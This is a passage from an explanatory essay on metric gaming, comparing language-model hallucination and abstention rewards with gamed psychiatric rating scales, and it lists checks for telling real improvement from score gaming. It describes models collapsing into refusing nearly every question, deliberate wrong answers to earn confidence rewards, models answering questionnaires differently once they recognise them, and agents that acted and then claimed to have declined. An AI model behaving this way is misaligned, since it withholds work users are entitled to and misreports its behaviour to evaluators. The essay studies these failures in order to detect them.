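|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
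| Qwen, before training | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

KARL scores clearly higher on accuracy and on a reliability score that Gao and colleagues use to rank the methods. However, the fixed reward does better for Qwen when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, even though the model trained with it declined 83% of the questions. KARL's rule also encourages some poor guesses. If a model has a 20% chance of being right and makes eight attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one will be right, in which case the rule penalises refusing.

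According to Che and colleagues, collapse also requires that answering every training question would earn a negative reward on average. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 and its training data may have been easier, for instance because the model could consult retrieved documents. Gao and colleagues saw collapse with the same reward, which fits this account because their Llama model started with more wrong answers than right ones. A developer can check whether the average would be negative before training by having the model answer a sample of the questions and averaging the rewards.

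A reward can give good results even when a model could earn full marks by always declining to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Yet its Qwen3-8B model declined mainly where it would have been wrong, and the precision of its attempted answers rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The paper's explanation is that the smallest change that earns the reward is to keep the confident right answers and replace the doubtful ones. That depends on training keeping the model close to the original, and the reward itself would not prevent the model from drifting into refusal in a longer or more aggressive run.

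Che and colleagues propose removing refusals from training. Their model answers every question and gives a confidence estimate. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold below which the system declines. The reward combines correctness with a Brier term at half the weight, which is within the range that doesn't reward deliberate errors. On the mixture that had silenced the 1.5B model, this method raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence estimates came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work with confidence the model states in words. If it does, a developer could change the threshold for medical or casual use without retraining the model.

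## What psychiatry learned from gamed questionnaires

Psychiatrists dealt with gamed scores long before language models were trained to decline to answer questions. *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) notes that most psychiatric conditions have no objective biomarker, so clinical trials depend on subjective ratings. Those ratings usually come from a symptom scale, which turns a list of symptoms into a single number.

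The PHQ-9 is a common depression scale that patients fill in themselves. They report how often nine problems, such as low mood or poor sleep, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each item scores 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. For the Hamilton scale and the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS), a clinician interviews the patient and rates each symptom. The usual Hamilton version has 17 items and a maximum of 52, and the MADRS has ten items and a maximum of 60.

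All three are proxies for how ill someone is. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more identifies 88% of people with major depression and wrongly flags 15% of people without it, according to *Brief Mindfulness Intervention vs. Health Enhancement Program for Patients Undergoing Dialysis*. Other conditions can also raise a score. *Effectiveness of Pharmacotherapy for Depression after Adult Traumatic Brain Injury* warns that brain injury and depression share symptoms, so an injured patient may get a high Hamilton score without being very depressed.

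These errors occur even when nobody gains from a particular score. Once something depends on the score, the clinician, the patient or the organisation that collects the forms may have a reason to change it. The evidence is most detailed for clinicians in drug trials.

### Raters and the entry cut-off

Antidepressant trials usually admit only patients whose depression score reaches a minimum. The most common cut-off on the Hamilton scale is 20, according to a review cited in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* (Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle, 2023). Sponsors generally pay research sites for each patient they enrol, and many patients want to take part. *Baseline reliability and early response in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum, 2020) describes a temptation for both sites and patients to exaggerate symptoms until the score is high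 enough. Researchers call the result *baseline inflation*. It doesn't require conscious dishonesty, because a rater who is unsure between 2 and 3 on several items can inflate the total by choosing 3 each time.

Rho, a contract research company, illustrates the effect with a bell curve of scores. Patients who should score just below the cut-off score just above it instead. At the next visit they no longer have to qualify, so their scores return to where they would have been, which looks like improvement.

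Suppose a trial with a cut-off of 20 enrols 100 patients. Sixty have true scores that average 24. The other 40 have true scores that average 17, but their raters record 21. The recorded average at the start is 22.8 and the true average is 21.2. If nobody's health changes and later ratings are accurate, the recorded average still falls by 1.6 points.

This happens in both the drug group and the placebo group, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. Inflation harms the trial by admitting patients who aren't sick enough. If the drug lowers the scores of the 60 sicker patients by 3 points more than placebo does, and does nothing extra for the other 40, the measured benefit shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. With the same variation between patients, the trial would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. Inflation therefore makes every treatment look effective in a before-and-after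 comparison, but makes a good drug look weak compared with placebo. The sponsor may lose a drug that works, while the site still gets its fee.

Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues (2010), in *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial*, measured the problem by having two raters interview each patient separately at three visits, one at the site and one central rater by video. Neither rater knew the other's score. Entry required a site score above 17. Of the patients who met that requirement, 35% would not have qualified on the central raters' scores.

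Patients on placebo improved by an average of 7.52 points according to the site ratings and 3.18 according to the central ratings. Scores fell by more than half for 28% of these patients in the site ratings and 14% in the central ratings. When Kobak and colleagues looked only at patients whom both raters considered eligible, the two sets of ratings no longer differed significantly, which suggests that most of the gap came from patients whose eligibility the raters disagreed about.

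A gap of 4.3 points is large compared with the benefit of antidepressants over placebo. Across 232 trials, Meyerson and colleagues found a median improvement of 47% on the drug and 33% on placebo. For a patient who starts at 24 on the Hamilton scale, that difference is about three points. Some researchers treat seven points as the smallest fall a clinician would notice, because that was the average fall among patients whom clinicians called "minimally improved". *One (effect) size does not fit at all* disputes this figure, partly because the original analysis proposed a relative fall of 25% to 35% instead of a fixed number. If the seven-point threshold is right, the average placebo patient improved noticeably according to the site ratings, but had less than half the necessary fall according to the central ratings.

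### How much of the inflation is chance

A cut-off produces some of this pattern even when raters are scrupulous. Depression and its ratings both vary from day to day, so a patient is more likely to qualify on a bad day or when the rater scores high. This is regressional Goodhart, the same effect that makes the best of twenty checkpoints look better than it is. If true Hamilton scores average 18 with a standard deviation of 4, and rating error has a standard deviation of 3, patients recorded at 20 or above will average 23.3 on recorded scores and 21.4 on true scores. A second rating would be almost two points lower on average.

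In the study with two raters, the site scores had passed through this filter and the central scores hadn't, so chance alone would have made them differ. But chance on a single day probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the site ratings were still higher a week later and the two sets agreed only at the end of the trial. Raters could have produced that pattern by remembering their earlier scores or by being slow to admit that a patient was less ill than they had recorded. Kobak also worked for MedAvante, a company that sold central ratings.

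More recent evidence has the same weakness. Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies*, compared 7,034 starting scores on the MADRS from 20 trials. Patients qualified by their MADRS score in 14 trials and by their Hamilton score in the other six. The average MADRS score was 34.3 in the first group and 31.0 in the second. After adjusting for how strict each cut-off was, they put the difference at 2.6 points and attribute it to raters who knew the threshold. But selecting patients by MADRS score also favours those whose scores were too high by chance, and some of the 2.6 points must come from that. They acknowledge that they lacked the reverse comparison, which would show whether Hamilton scores are higher when patients qualify by the Hamilton scale.

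Experienced raters can also score too high when no trial place depends on the result. Bossio Botero and colleagues had five of them interview four simulated patients, each voiced by a language model with a preset severity on the MADRS. The raters scored each of the ten items about half a point too high on average, which adds up to roughly five points on the total. Their agreement on the total score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, so raters can agree closely and still all be wrong. The simulated patients may have described their symptoms too vividly, so the study doesn't show that clinicians overrate real people.

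A second measure of the same patient can provide a rough check on the first. In a Japanese trial, patients needed a MADRS score of at least 28 on three occasions to receive either esketamine nasal spray or a placebo. *Efficacy and safety of fixed doses of intranasal Esketamine* reports that 32 of 202 patients were rated less severely ill overall than expected from their MADRS scores. The researchers suspected inflated starting scores and thought these might have contributed to the large improvement on placebo.

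### Hiding the cut-off and adding another rater

*Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* recommends two remedies: using different scales to admit patients and to measure the result, and keeping the entry criteria from patients and investigators. If the Hamilton scale determines who enters and the MADRS measures improvement, a rater who inflates the Hamilton score has less reason to inflate the MADRS score. The scores are still not fully separate when the same person fills in both scales on the same day, because a rater who has just recorded severe insomnia on one is unlikely to record good sleep on the other.

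Trials can also conceal the start of treatment from both patients and staff. Many trials used an older design that gave every patient a placebo for the first week and dropped those who improved. The patients didn't know about this week, but the staff did, and they also knew that patients had to stay above the cut-off to continue. In two such trials described by Targum, only 33 of 627 patients improved by a quarter or more during the week. Early improvement was about five times as common in two further trials where the staff didn't know the starting date either. One likely reason for the difference is that raters kept scores up when they knew patients still had to qualify. Targum also cites an analysis of 101 depression studies in which the older design neither lowered the response to placebo nor made drug effects easier to detect.

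Another way to blind raters is to hide how far along in treatment a patient is. In *Treatment of trauma-affected refugees with venlafaxine versus sertraline combined with psychotherapy*, medical students did the Hamilton interviews without knowing whether the patient had been treated yet. Raters blinded this way can't inflate the "before" score because they don't know which score that is.

Sponsors also bring in outside assessors. Freeman, Pooley and colleagues (2017), in *Guarding the Gate*, used remote interviews to check patients whom the sites had already judged eligible. Mahableshwarkar, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015), in *A randomized, double-blind, duloxetine-referenced study comparing efficacy and tolerability*, had every patient complete a computerised MADRS alongside the clinician's rating, to control for differences between raters. Their results section gives only the clinicians'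 scores, which averaged about 32 against a cut-off of 26. That average doesn't show how many patients scored just above the cut-off. The higher dose of the drug beat placebo by 2.8 points, only slightly more than the 2.6 points that Kott and colleagues attribute to the choice of entry scale.

Independent ratings aren't always better. In at least one trial, site raters reported a drug effect that didn't appear in the central raters' scores or the patients' own ratings. The site raters may have been biased, or they may have known their patients better.

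Some corrections create a new way to inflate the result. In one trial Targum describes, excluding patients whose self-rated symptoms had halved within two weeks raised the drug's effect size from 0.33 to 0.64. The researchers chose this exclusion after the trial was over. It also removed patients based on an outcome the drug may have influenced, so randomization no longer ensured that the remaining groups were comparable. Targum's distrust of sudden early improvement is reasonable, but a larger effect obtained this way is weak evidence that the drug works.

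### Payments for forms and targets for recovery

Institutions can distort a measure without anyone giving a false answer. In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which paid family doctors up to 25% more for meeting a long list of indicators. *Developing measures to capture the true value of primary care* calls it the world's largest scheme of its kind. A practice earns points according to the share of its patients who meet each indicator. *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England* explains that points start at a lower threshold and stop increasing at an upper one, and that the maximum payment for an indicator broadly reflects the effort it requires rather than the health gain expected from it.

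From 2006 to 2013 the scheme paid practices to use a symptom questionnaire when they diagnosed a new case of depression. The reason was sound: according to *Patient-reported outcome measures for monitoring primary care patients with depression*, family doctors often misjudge how severe a depression is, so treatment doesn't reach the patients most likely to benefit. But the payment was for completing the form, so it gave doctors no reason to falsify the score or to use it.

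In a 2009 *BMJ* paper, Tony Kendrick and colleagues examined the records of about 2,300 patients from the first year. The PHQ-9 classed 84% of the patients who took it as depressed enough to need treatment, while a rival questionnaire classed only 56% that way. Yet doctors prescribed drugs and referred patients at similar rates whichever form they had used. Patients with higher scores got more treatment, so doctors weren't ignoring the forms entirely, but they evidently didn't follow the official categories. Kendrick's group later ran a randomised trial, PROMDEP, in which practices used the PHQ-9 to monitor patients after diagnosis. After 12 weeks, these patients' depression was not clearly better than that of patients who received usual care.

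The effect of the wider scheme is still disputed. *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact* cites studies in which recorded quality fell on many indicators once the payments for them stopped. The fall could mean that the payments had improved care, as supporters can argue, or that doctors went on giving the same care but stopped recording it. The records alone are not enough to tell which happened. *Do pay-for-performance schemes improve quality in community pharmacy?* reports that systematic reviews criticise the scheme for relying on such process indicators without strong evidence that patients' health improved.

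England's talking therapy service, NHS Talking Therapies, has targets for the scores themselves. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7, at each session. The service counts someone as recovered if at least one score was above its clinical cut-off at the start and both are below at the end. For years the national target was a recovery rate of 50%. Under this rule, a patient who goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 can count as recovered, while one who improves far more, from 25 to 12, doesn't. A service that wanted an easy way to hit the target would look for patients who start just above the cut-off.

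A recovery rate, like a hallucination rate, can mislead because of what its denominator leaves out. It covers only people who finish a course of treatment, defined as attending at least two sessions. Suppose 1,000 people start, 400 leave after one session and 300 of the remaining 600 recover. The service can correctly report a recovery rate of 50%, although only 30% of those who started recovered.

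Defenders of the service point out that it collects scores from nearly everyone who finishes treatment, which few health services manage, and that it publishes them. NHS England has since moved its targets to *reliable* improvement and *reliable* recovery, which require a change larger than measurement error would normally produce, such as six points on the PHQ-9. This removes the reward for moving a patient from 10 to 9. The targets still exclude patients who leave early, and the staff whose results depend on the forms often go through them with the patient. These conditions create incentives to distort the figures, but they don't show that any particular service has done so.

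### Patients who exaggerate or conceal

*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists stigma as a reason patients hide symptoms, and disability claims, compensation and prescriptions as reasons they exaggerate them. In the paper's simulation, an interviewer that tracked suspicious answers and followed up on them graded severity correctly in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for one that worked through a fixed list. Language models played both the patients and the interviewers, so misreporting by real patients may be harder to detect.

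Psychologists' best-known defence is to build checks into the questionnaire. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) consists of several hundred statements that people mark true or false. Besides its clinical scales, it has *validity scales* that assess how someone answered. One counts claims to virtues that hardly anybody has, such as never getting angry, and a high score suggests that the person is trying to look good. Another counts symptoms that very few people report. Someone who claims many of them may be exaggerating, answering at random, or very ill.

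That last possibility caused difficulty because the original scale counted symptoms as rare if few people in the general population reported them. People with severe mental illness do report some of those symptoms, so the sickest patients could be wrongly identified as faking. Later versions of the questionnaire added a scale of symptoms that are rare even among psychiatric inpatients, which is a fairer comparison for someone who claims to be such a patient.

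Other tests catch people who pretend to have lost abilities. In a typical one, the patient sees 50 pictures and then picks out each of them from a pair. Guessing gets about 25 right, and a guesser gets 18 or fewer only about 3% of the time. Someone who scores far below 25 has probably recognised the right pictures and avoided them. A model that answers wrongly on purpose to earn a reward for low confidence would show the same pattern on a multiple-choice test. Most people who exaggerate don't score that low, so psychologists set the pass mark much higher, at a level that patients with genuine brain injuries nearly always reach.

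Coaching weakens these checks. In simulation studies, researchers ask healthy volunteers to fake an illness and coach some of them. Learning the symptoms generally helps the volunteers less than learning how the validity scales work. A volunteer who knows that the test includes implausibly rare symptoms can avoid reporting those and exaggerate only the common ones. Test publishers therefore restrict access to the questions and scoring keys, and psychologists debate how much to tell patients about validity testing in advance.

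Even an uncompromised test can accuse many honest people. Suppose it catches 80% of those who are faking (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who aren't (its specificity), and that 10% of the people who take it are faking. Among 1,000 people, it flags 80 of the 100 fakers and 90 of the 900 honest patients. Only 80 of the 170 people it flags, or 47%, are faking. With *s* for sensitivity, *q* for specificity and *π* for the share who fake, the general formula is

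$$P(\text{faking} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)}$$

The answer depends heavily on *π*. If 40% of the people tested are faking, as might be the case among claimants whom an insurer already suspects, 84% of those flagged are faking. If 2% are faking, as might be the case in an ordinary clinic, only 14% of those flagged are, which makes a flag very poor evidence there.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If both tests had to flag a person, they would flag 64 of the 100 fakers and 9 honest patients out of the 1,000 people tested. About 88% of those flagged would be faking, but 36 fakers would be missed. In practice the mistakes are rarely independent, because a confused or very ill patient is likely to fail both tests.

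### Misreading the form

People also give misleading answers without any motive. The wording of the PHQ concerns how often a problem has *bothered* the person, and its creators meant the word to count. In a study of the eight-item version by Margarita Panayiotou and colleagues, which appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in December 2025, only 21% of 503 adults from the general population read the instructions that way. Among 349 people with moderate to severe depression, 12% did. The figures come from Psychiatric News' *Are Patients Filling Out the PHQ Screener Correctly?*

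The researchers also described someone who overslept nearly every day and was comfortable with it. On the intended reading, that person shouldn't report a sleep problem, but only 55% of the general group and 16% of the depressed group answered that way. Explaining the distinction changed little, since only 22% of the general group and 10% of the depressed group said they would in future consider how bothersome a symptom was. The study used slightly adapted wording and needs replication elsewhere.

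Misreading calls for a different response from gaming. Baseline inflation should shrink when the cut-off is secret or nothing depends on it, while a misunderstanding of the word "bothered" will persist until somebody rewrites the question. A distortion is more likely to be gaming if it goes in the rewarded direction and weakens when the reward is removed. Doctors and researchers relied on these totals for more than two decades while most respondents were apparently answering a somewhat different question. The totals could still be useful, because frequent symptoms are usually unpleasant, but nobody could have learned this from the scores.

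### Language models that recognise the questionnaire

Some language models answer psychiatric questionnaires differently when they recognize them. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients for up to four weeks. They first asked open questions from a list for human therapists and told the models they could trust their therapist. They then asked the models to answer more than twenty standard questionnaires "as honestly as you can", sometimes presenting one item at a time and sometimes the whole questionnaire at once.

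When given the whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and gave answers that showed few or no symptoms. Gemini didn't do this. The table shows scores from one version of each model, with the item-by-item score first and the whole-questionnaire score second. Higher scores mean more symptoms.

| Questionnaire and range | ChatGPT, extended thinking | Grok, 4 Expert | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
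|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), 0–21 | 12 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 15 → 19 |
| Worry (PSWQ), 16–80 | 80 → 16 | 27 → 16 | 76 → 80 |
| Depression (EPDS), 0–30 | 15 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 22 → 16 |
| Obsessions and compulsions (OCI-R), 0–72 | 24 → 0 | 19 → 0 | 65 → 53 |

ChatGPT's worry score went from the highest possible to the lowest. In a person, this change would suggest that they had worked out what the questionnaire was for and wanted a healthy score.

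The pattern is less consistent across all the versions. ChatGPT in its instant mode scored zero for anxiety in both formats, and its score on an autism screening test rose from 3 to 30 out of 42 when the prompt contained the whole questionnaire. Answers from a second version of Grok still indicated considerable worry in that format. Parts of the paper's text also link high ChatGPT scores to the whole-questionnaire format, but its table shows most of them in the other format. The table gives a single score for each condition, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the test.

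Khadangi and colleagues call the low-symptom answers strategic, which may credit the models with too much intent. A model that recognises the GAD-7 has probably seen many copies of it in its training text, along with scoring rules and advice, and that training may simply make a row of zeros likely. Zero is arguably also the correct answer for a system that doesn't sleep or have a body that could tremble. The high scores came from a model that had spent a long conversation playing a therapy client. When a human patient gives two different scores, one can ask which is closer to the illness, but it isn't clear that a model has any condition for either score to measure.

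The researchers describe their use of human cut-offs as a metaphor, not a diagnosis, and don't claim that the models suffer. But they argue that the answers go beyond role-play, because Grok and Gemini kept returning to the same few themes, such as fear of error and harsh training, across dozens of questions. Consistency within one long conversation is weak evidence for this, since a model continuing a story tends to keep it coherent. One trait also doesn't look very stable, because its score went from maximum to minimum when the layout of the questions changed. Anthropic's Claude refused to play the client or to answer as though the questionnaires described an inner life, which suggests that a developer's training choices largely determine what such a test finds.

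The safer finding is that the results depended on the test format. The same model gave opposite results when it was given one item and when it was given all of them, and when it was given all of them, its output often named the test. An evaluator who had used only one format would have reported either a very anxious model or a perfectly calm one.

### How far the comparison goes

Experience in psychiatry suggests that language model scores should be most distorted where a threshold has consequences, and that selection and small judgement calls can distort them without any plan to deceive. A comparison group protects against this better than a before-and-after comparison, because inflation that affects both groups cancels out. Someone who doesn't know what depends on the rating should provide a second one.

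The comparison is weaker in one respect, because training on a score changes the model being scored. When a rater writes 21 for a patient who should get 17, the patient's depression stays the same, and a better interview can still measure it correctly. But we can't assume that a model rewarded for low calibration error still has its old confidence behind a false report. The change can be useful if the reward is sound, but it can also damage the model in a way that a questionnaire doesn't damage a patient, as when the search agent learned to decline almost everything.

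Patients and models also differ in motive. Patients who game a questionnaire want compensation or a place in a trial, and clinicians can often guess from the setting which way the answers will be skewed. A model can learn to game a score in training without any such motive. Hiding the cut-off also works less well against a model. A rater who doesn't know the cut-off can't aim for it, but a model trained on a reward with a hidden threshold will tend to find it by trial and error. The problem is worse for validity scales, because a coached patient gets one piece of advice before one test, while a model gets thousands of graded attempts at passing a validity check that its developer adds to the reward.

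Evaluators of language models have two advantages over psychiatrists. They usually have an answer key for factual questions, while psychiatrists have none for how depressed a patient is. They can also repeat the test. A patient remembers the last interview and has changed since, but a developer can keep a copy of the model from before it was trained on the score and ask both versions the same questions.

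## Checking whether a better score means better behaviour

A developer who has an answer key and a saved copy of the earlier model can run seven checks on a claimed improvement. They are listed roughly from least to most work, so that the developer can reject a bad claim before having to recruit readers. Each check misses some problems, but another check catches most of them.

### Empty strategies

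The first check, which takes an afternoon, is to write a few trivial programs and score their output as if it came from a model. A program that states the same confidence every time can get a perfect ECE, one that declines every question gets a hallucination rate of zero, one that writes a single safe sentence gets near-perfect factual precision, and one that copies the source text gets perfect faithfulness. If one of these programs gets the best score on a metric, the developer should reject that metric, or at least never use it alone.

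An empty strategy can also beat a model when the score is sound. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions and told them to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. All 12 scored below a program that declined every question, because they guessed too often. A score is flawed if an empty strategy gets the best possible mark or beats a model that is plainly more useful. Otherwise, the empty strategy's result is a baseline to report next to the model's.

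This check only catches strategies that somebody thought of. A trained model may learn a combination nobody scripted, such as declining a third of the questions and padding its answers to the rest.

### Answer length as a hallucination detector

Hallucination detectors need the same check. They give each answer a suspicion score, and researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well those scores rank wrong answers above right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared five such detectors with a very simple baseline, the average length of several answers to the same question.

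For answers from Mistral-7B, length had an average AUROC of 0.713. Only semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers differ, did better, at 0.732. For Llama-3.1-8B, length scored 0.721 and beat only one of the five detectors. Length is therefore not a reliable detector, but there is little reason to use an elaborate method that can't beat it. Some methods may even be measuring length indirectly. Eigenscore's scores, for example, had a correlation with length of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

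Earlier evaluations missed this partly because of how they labelled answers. Many used ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and treated a low score as a hallucination. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below the cut-off, whether or not they were right. A detector that responded to length therefore agreed with the labels, which also depended on length. Repeating an answer's sentences four times, which adds no information, raised AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964.

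Perplexity, a detector that measures how low a probability a model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852 on one Mistral test. This fell to 0.584 when a language model labelled the answers instead. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the original, the drop is 31%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

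The new labels have problems too. On 200 answers that people had labelled, the model judge had a precision of 0.74, compared with 0.40 for ROUGE. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could gain credit just by recognising "I don't know".

### How each question moved

In the second check, the developer compares the old and new versions question by question and records whether each response changed between right, wrong and declined. The table shows the 100-question example, starting from a model that answers everything.

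| Old answer → new response | Declines the weak 40 | Declines 40 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 54 | 37 |
| Right → declined | 8 | 25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 6 | 23 |
| Wrong → declined | 32 | 15 |

Selective refusal avoids 32 errors but loses 8 right answers, so 80% of the refusals avoid an error. With random refusal, the share is 38%, the old model's error rate. That rate is the right baseline because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will match it on average.

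Whether the refusals are worth their cost depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If *e* refusals avoid an error and *l* lose a right answer, then at a confidence threshold *t* the refusals raise the penalised score when

$$\frac{l}{e+l} < t$$

In the example, selective refusal pays at any threshold above 20%, and random refusal only above 62%.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a prompting method that makes a model list the facts it needs, rate its confidence in each, and answer only if the average is high enough. Across eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions, the method cut wrong answers from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%. The models declined about 100 questions each. On average, 31% of those refusals avoided an error that the model made when it had to answer, and 69% lost a right answer. Random refusals would have avoided an error 13% of the time. But the models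 still lost about two right answers for each error they avoided, so the refusals improve the score only if the scoring threshold is above roughly 69%.

These figures are best treated as an illustration. Eight of the eleven models, from the old Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, had accuracies between 89.0% and 89.2% before the method was applied. This is odd for models of such different ability, and the paper doesn't explain it.

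Real transition tables also contain questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

### Error at equal coverage

An error rate usually falls when a model attempts fewer questions, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed. The developer sorts a model's answers from most to least confident and computes the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The result is a *risk-coverage curve*. For the *k* most confident answers, with *y* equal to 1 for a right answer, the risk is

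$$\text{risk}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-y_i)$$

When the model in the 100-question example reports its confidence truthfully, its error rate is 10% up to 60% coverage, 27.5% at 80% and 38% at 100%. When it reports the same confidence for every answer, the order of the answers is arbitrary and the curve is flat at 38%.

Suppose one model attempts 60% of the questions with a 15% error rate, and another attempts 90% with a 25% error rate. If the second model's error rate is only 12% on the 60% of questions where it is most confident, it is the better model despite its higher overall error rate, and a developer can make it safer by raising the confidence it needs to answer. If a model declines questions without stating any confidence, it has only one attempt rate and one error rate, and the developer can compare that error rate with the other model's at the same attempt rate.

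The curve also shows whether changing the required confidence affects coverage. When Şenol raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, coverage only fell from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' stated confidence was mostly above that range. Coverage fell to 87.6% at 0.9, so an operator who expected five distinct settings would have about two in practice.

A risk-coverage curve can be lower because the model knows more or because it is better at choosing which questions to answer. The error rate at full coverage helps separate the two, because it stays the same if only the choosing has improved. The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size, so calibration must be measured separately.

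### Changing the stated penalty

A model that weighs its confidence against the penalty for an error should decline to answer more often when that penalty rises. The fourth check is to ask the model the same questions under several stated thresholds, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the penalised score for this to 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, so that a wrong answer never loses more than one point.

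Keeping the wording fixed is important. In Moon's experiment, one extra line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who added the line and the threshold together could easily have attributed the whole increase to the threshold.

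The answers to individual questions give a stricter test. A model whose beliefs don't change has no reason to decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at a 90% threshold. Without the extra line, up to 40% of one version's questions got combinations of decisions that a model with fixed beliefs couldn't make if it followed the rule. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. The models largely ignored the threshold even when given the probability, so poor self-knowledge can't be the only problem.

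Results for larger models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) raised the stated penalty from 1 to 100 for 11 frontier models on mathematics, medical and science questions, but refusals stayed near zero. In the SimpleQA experiment, four frontier models nearly always declined more often as the threshold rose, though still not often enough. The questions and models differed, so a developer can't assume either result for a new model.

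If a model fails this check, the operator can apply the threshold outside the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering under high penalties even when their own stated confidence implied that they should decline, and that applying the best rule to that confidence afterwards improved the results. Moon similarly used the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, after adjusting it on labelled questions. This worked clearly better than the models' own refusals at a threshold of 50%, but when the adjustment and the test used different sets of questions, it did worse than those refusals at 75%. An operator should therefore adjust the confidence on questions like the ones users will ask.

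A model would pass this check if it declined a random 10%, 30% and then 60% of questions as the penalty rose, but the transition table at each threshold would show that the refusals were random.

### Answers to declined questions

A model can decline questions it would have answered correctly as well as ones it would have got wrong. The fifth check asks the declined questions again and requires an answer. In the 100-question example, the model that declined the questions it was weak on would get 8 of those 40 right, and the model that declined at random would get about 25. If the share of correct answers is above the threshold, the model is declining too often.

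This check showed that GPT-5-mini's refusals were mostly well chosen. Che and colleagues also used it to find that a model which had almost stopped answering was still right more than 90% of the time. The check also helps explain a poor penalised score. When Moon's models had to answer every question, they were right on only 35% to 61% of them, so some of their bad scores came from missing knowledge and some from poor decisions about when to answer.

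On multiple-choice questions, the developer has to allow for guessing. With four options, a forced accuracy of 40% suggests that the model knows the answer to about 20% of the declined questions and guesses the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. A result far below 25% suggests deliberate wrong answers, as in the psychologists' picture test.

The old version should answer the same questions. If it gets 60% right and the new version gets 20%, training has either damaged the model's knowledge or taught it to give wrong answers on purpose. The instruction to answer may also change the answers. Moon found that some comparisons depended on how questions were handled when their answers differed between prompts. As a control, the developer can give the same instruction on questions the model had already answered. If accuracy drops on those too, the instruction is causing some of the wrong answers.

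### Difficult and unanswerable questions

Average accuracy can hide losses on hard questions, as happened with some of the confidence rewards. The sixth check therefore splits the results by difficulty, measured by the old version's success rate over several attempts. The comparison should use fresh attempts. Otherwise, questions that the old version got right by luck will count as easy, and the new version will appear to have got worse at them.

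A model should also face questions that have no answer, each paired with a similar question that has one. A developer might delete a necessary number from a mathematics problem, or replace a real person with an invented one. The model passes a pair only if it answers the answerable question correctly and declines the other, so always answering or always declining scores zero. A model that answers with probability *a*, whatever the question, passes on average at most *a*(1 − *a*) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

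In their paired test of models that use software tools, Liu and colleagues found 115 cases in which the model carried out the action and then claimed to have declined. In one example, several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. To judge whether such a system refused, an evaluator has to inspect the log of actions as well as the final message.

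Paired items measure whether a model detects that something is missing or false. But many hallucinations occur on questions that have an answer the model hasn't learned, so a good paired score doesn't replace tests on ordinary questions.

### What readers do with the output

Only the last check measures the goal directly, and it is rare. Şenol, for example, leaves human assessment of refusals and usefulness to future work.

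A simple version randomly assigns readers to three groups. The first sees the old model's output, the second sees the new model's output, and the third sees the new model's output with its confidence statements removed. For each question, readers decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up, with the same payoffs as before (1 point for relying on a right answer, −2 for relying on a wrong one, 0 for looking it up). The difference in average score between the last two groups shows whether the confidence statements help, separately from any change in the answers.

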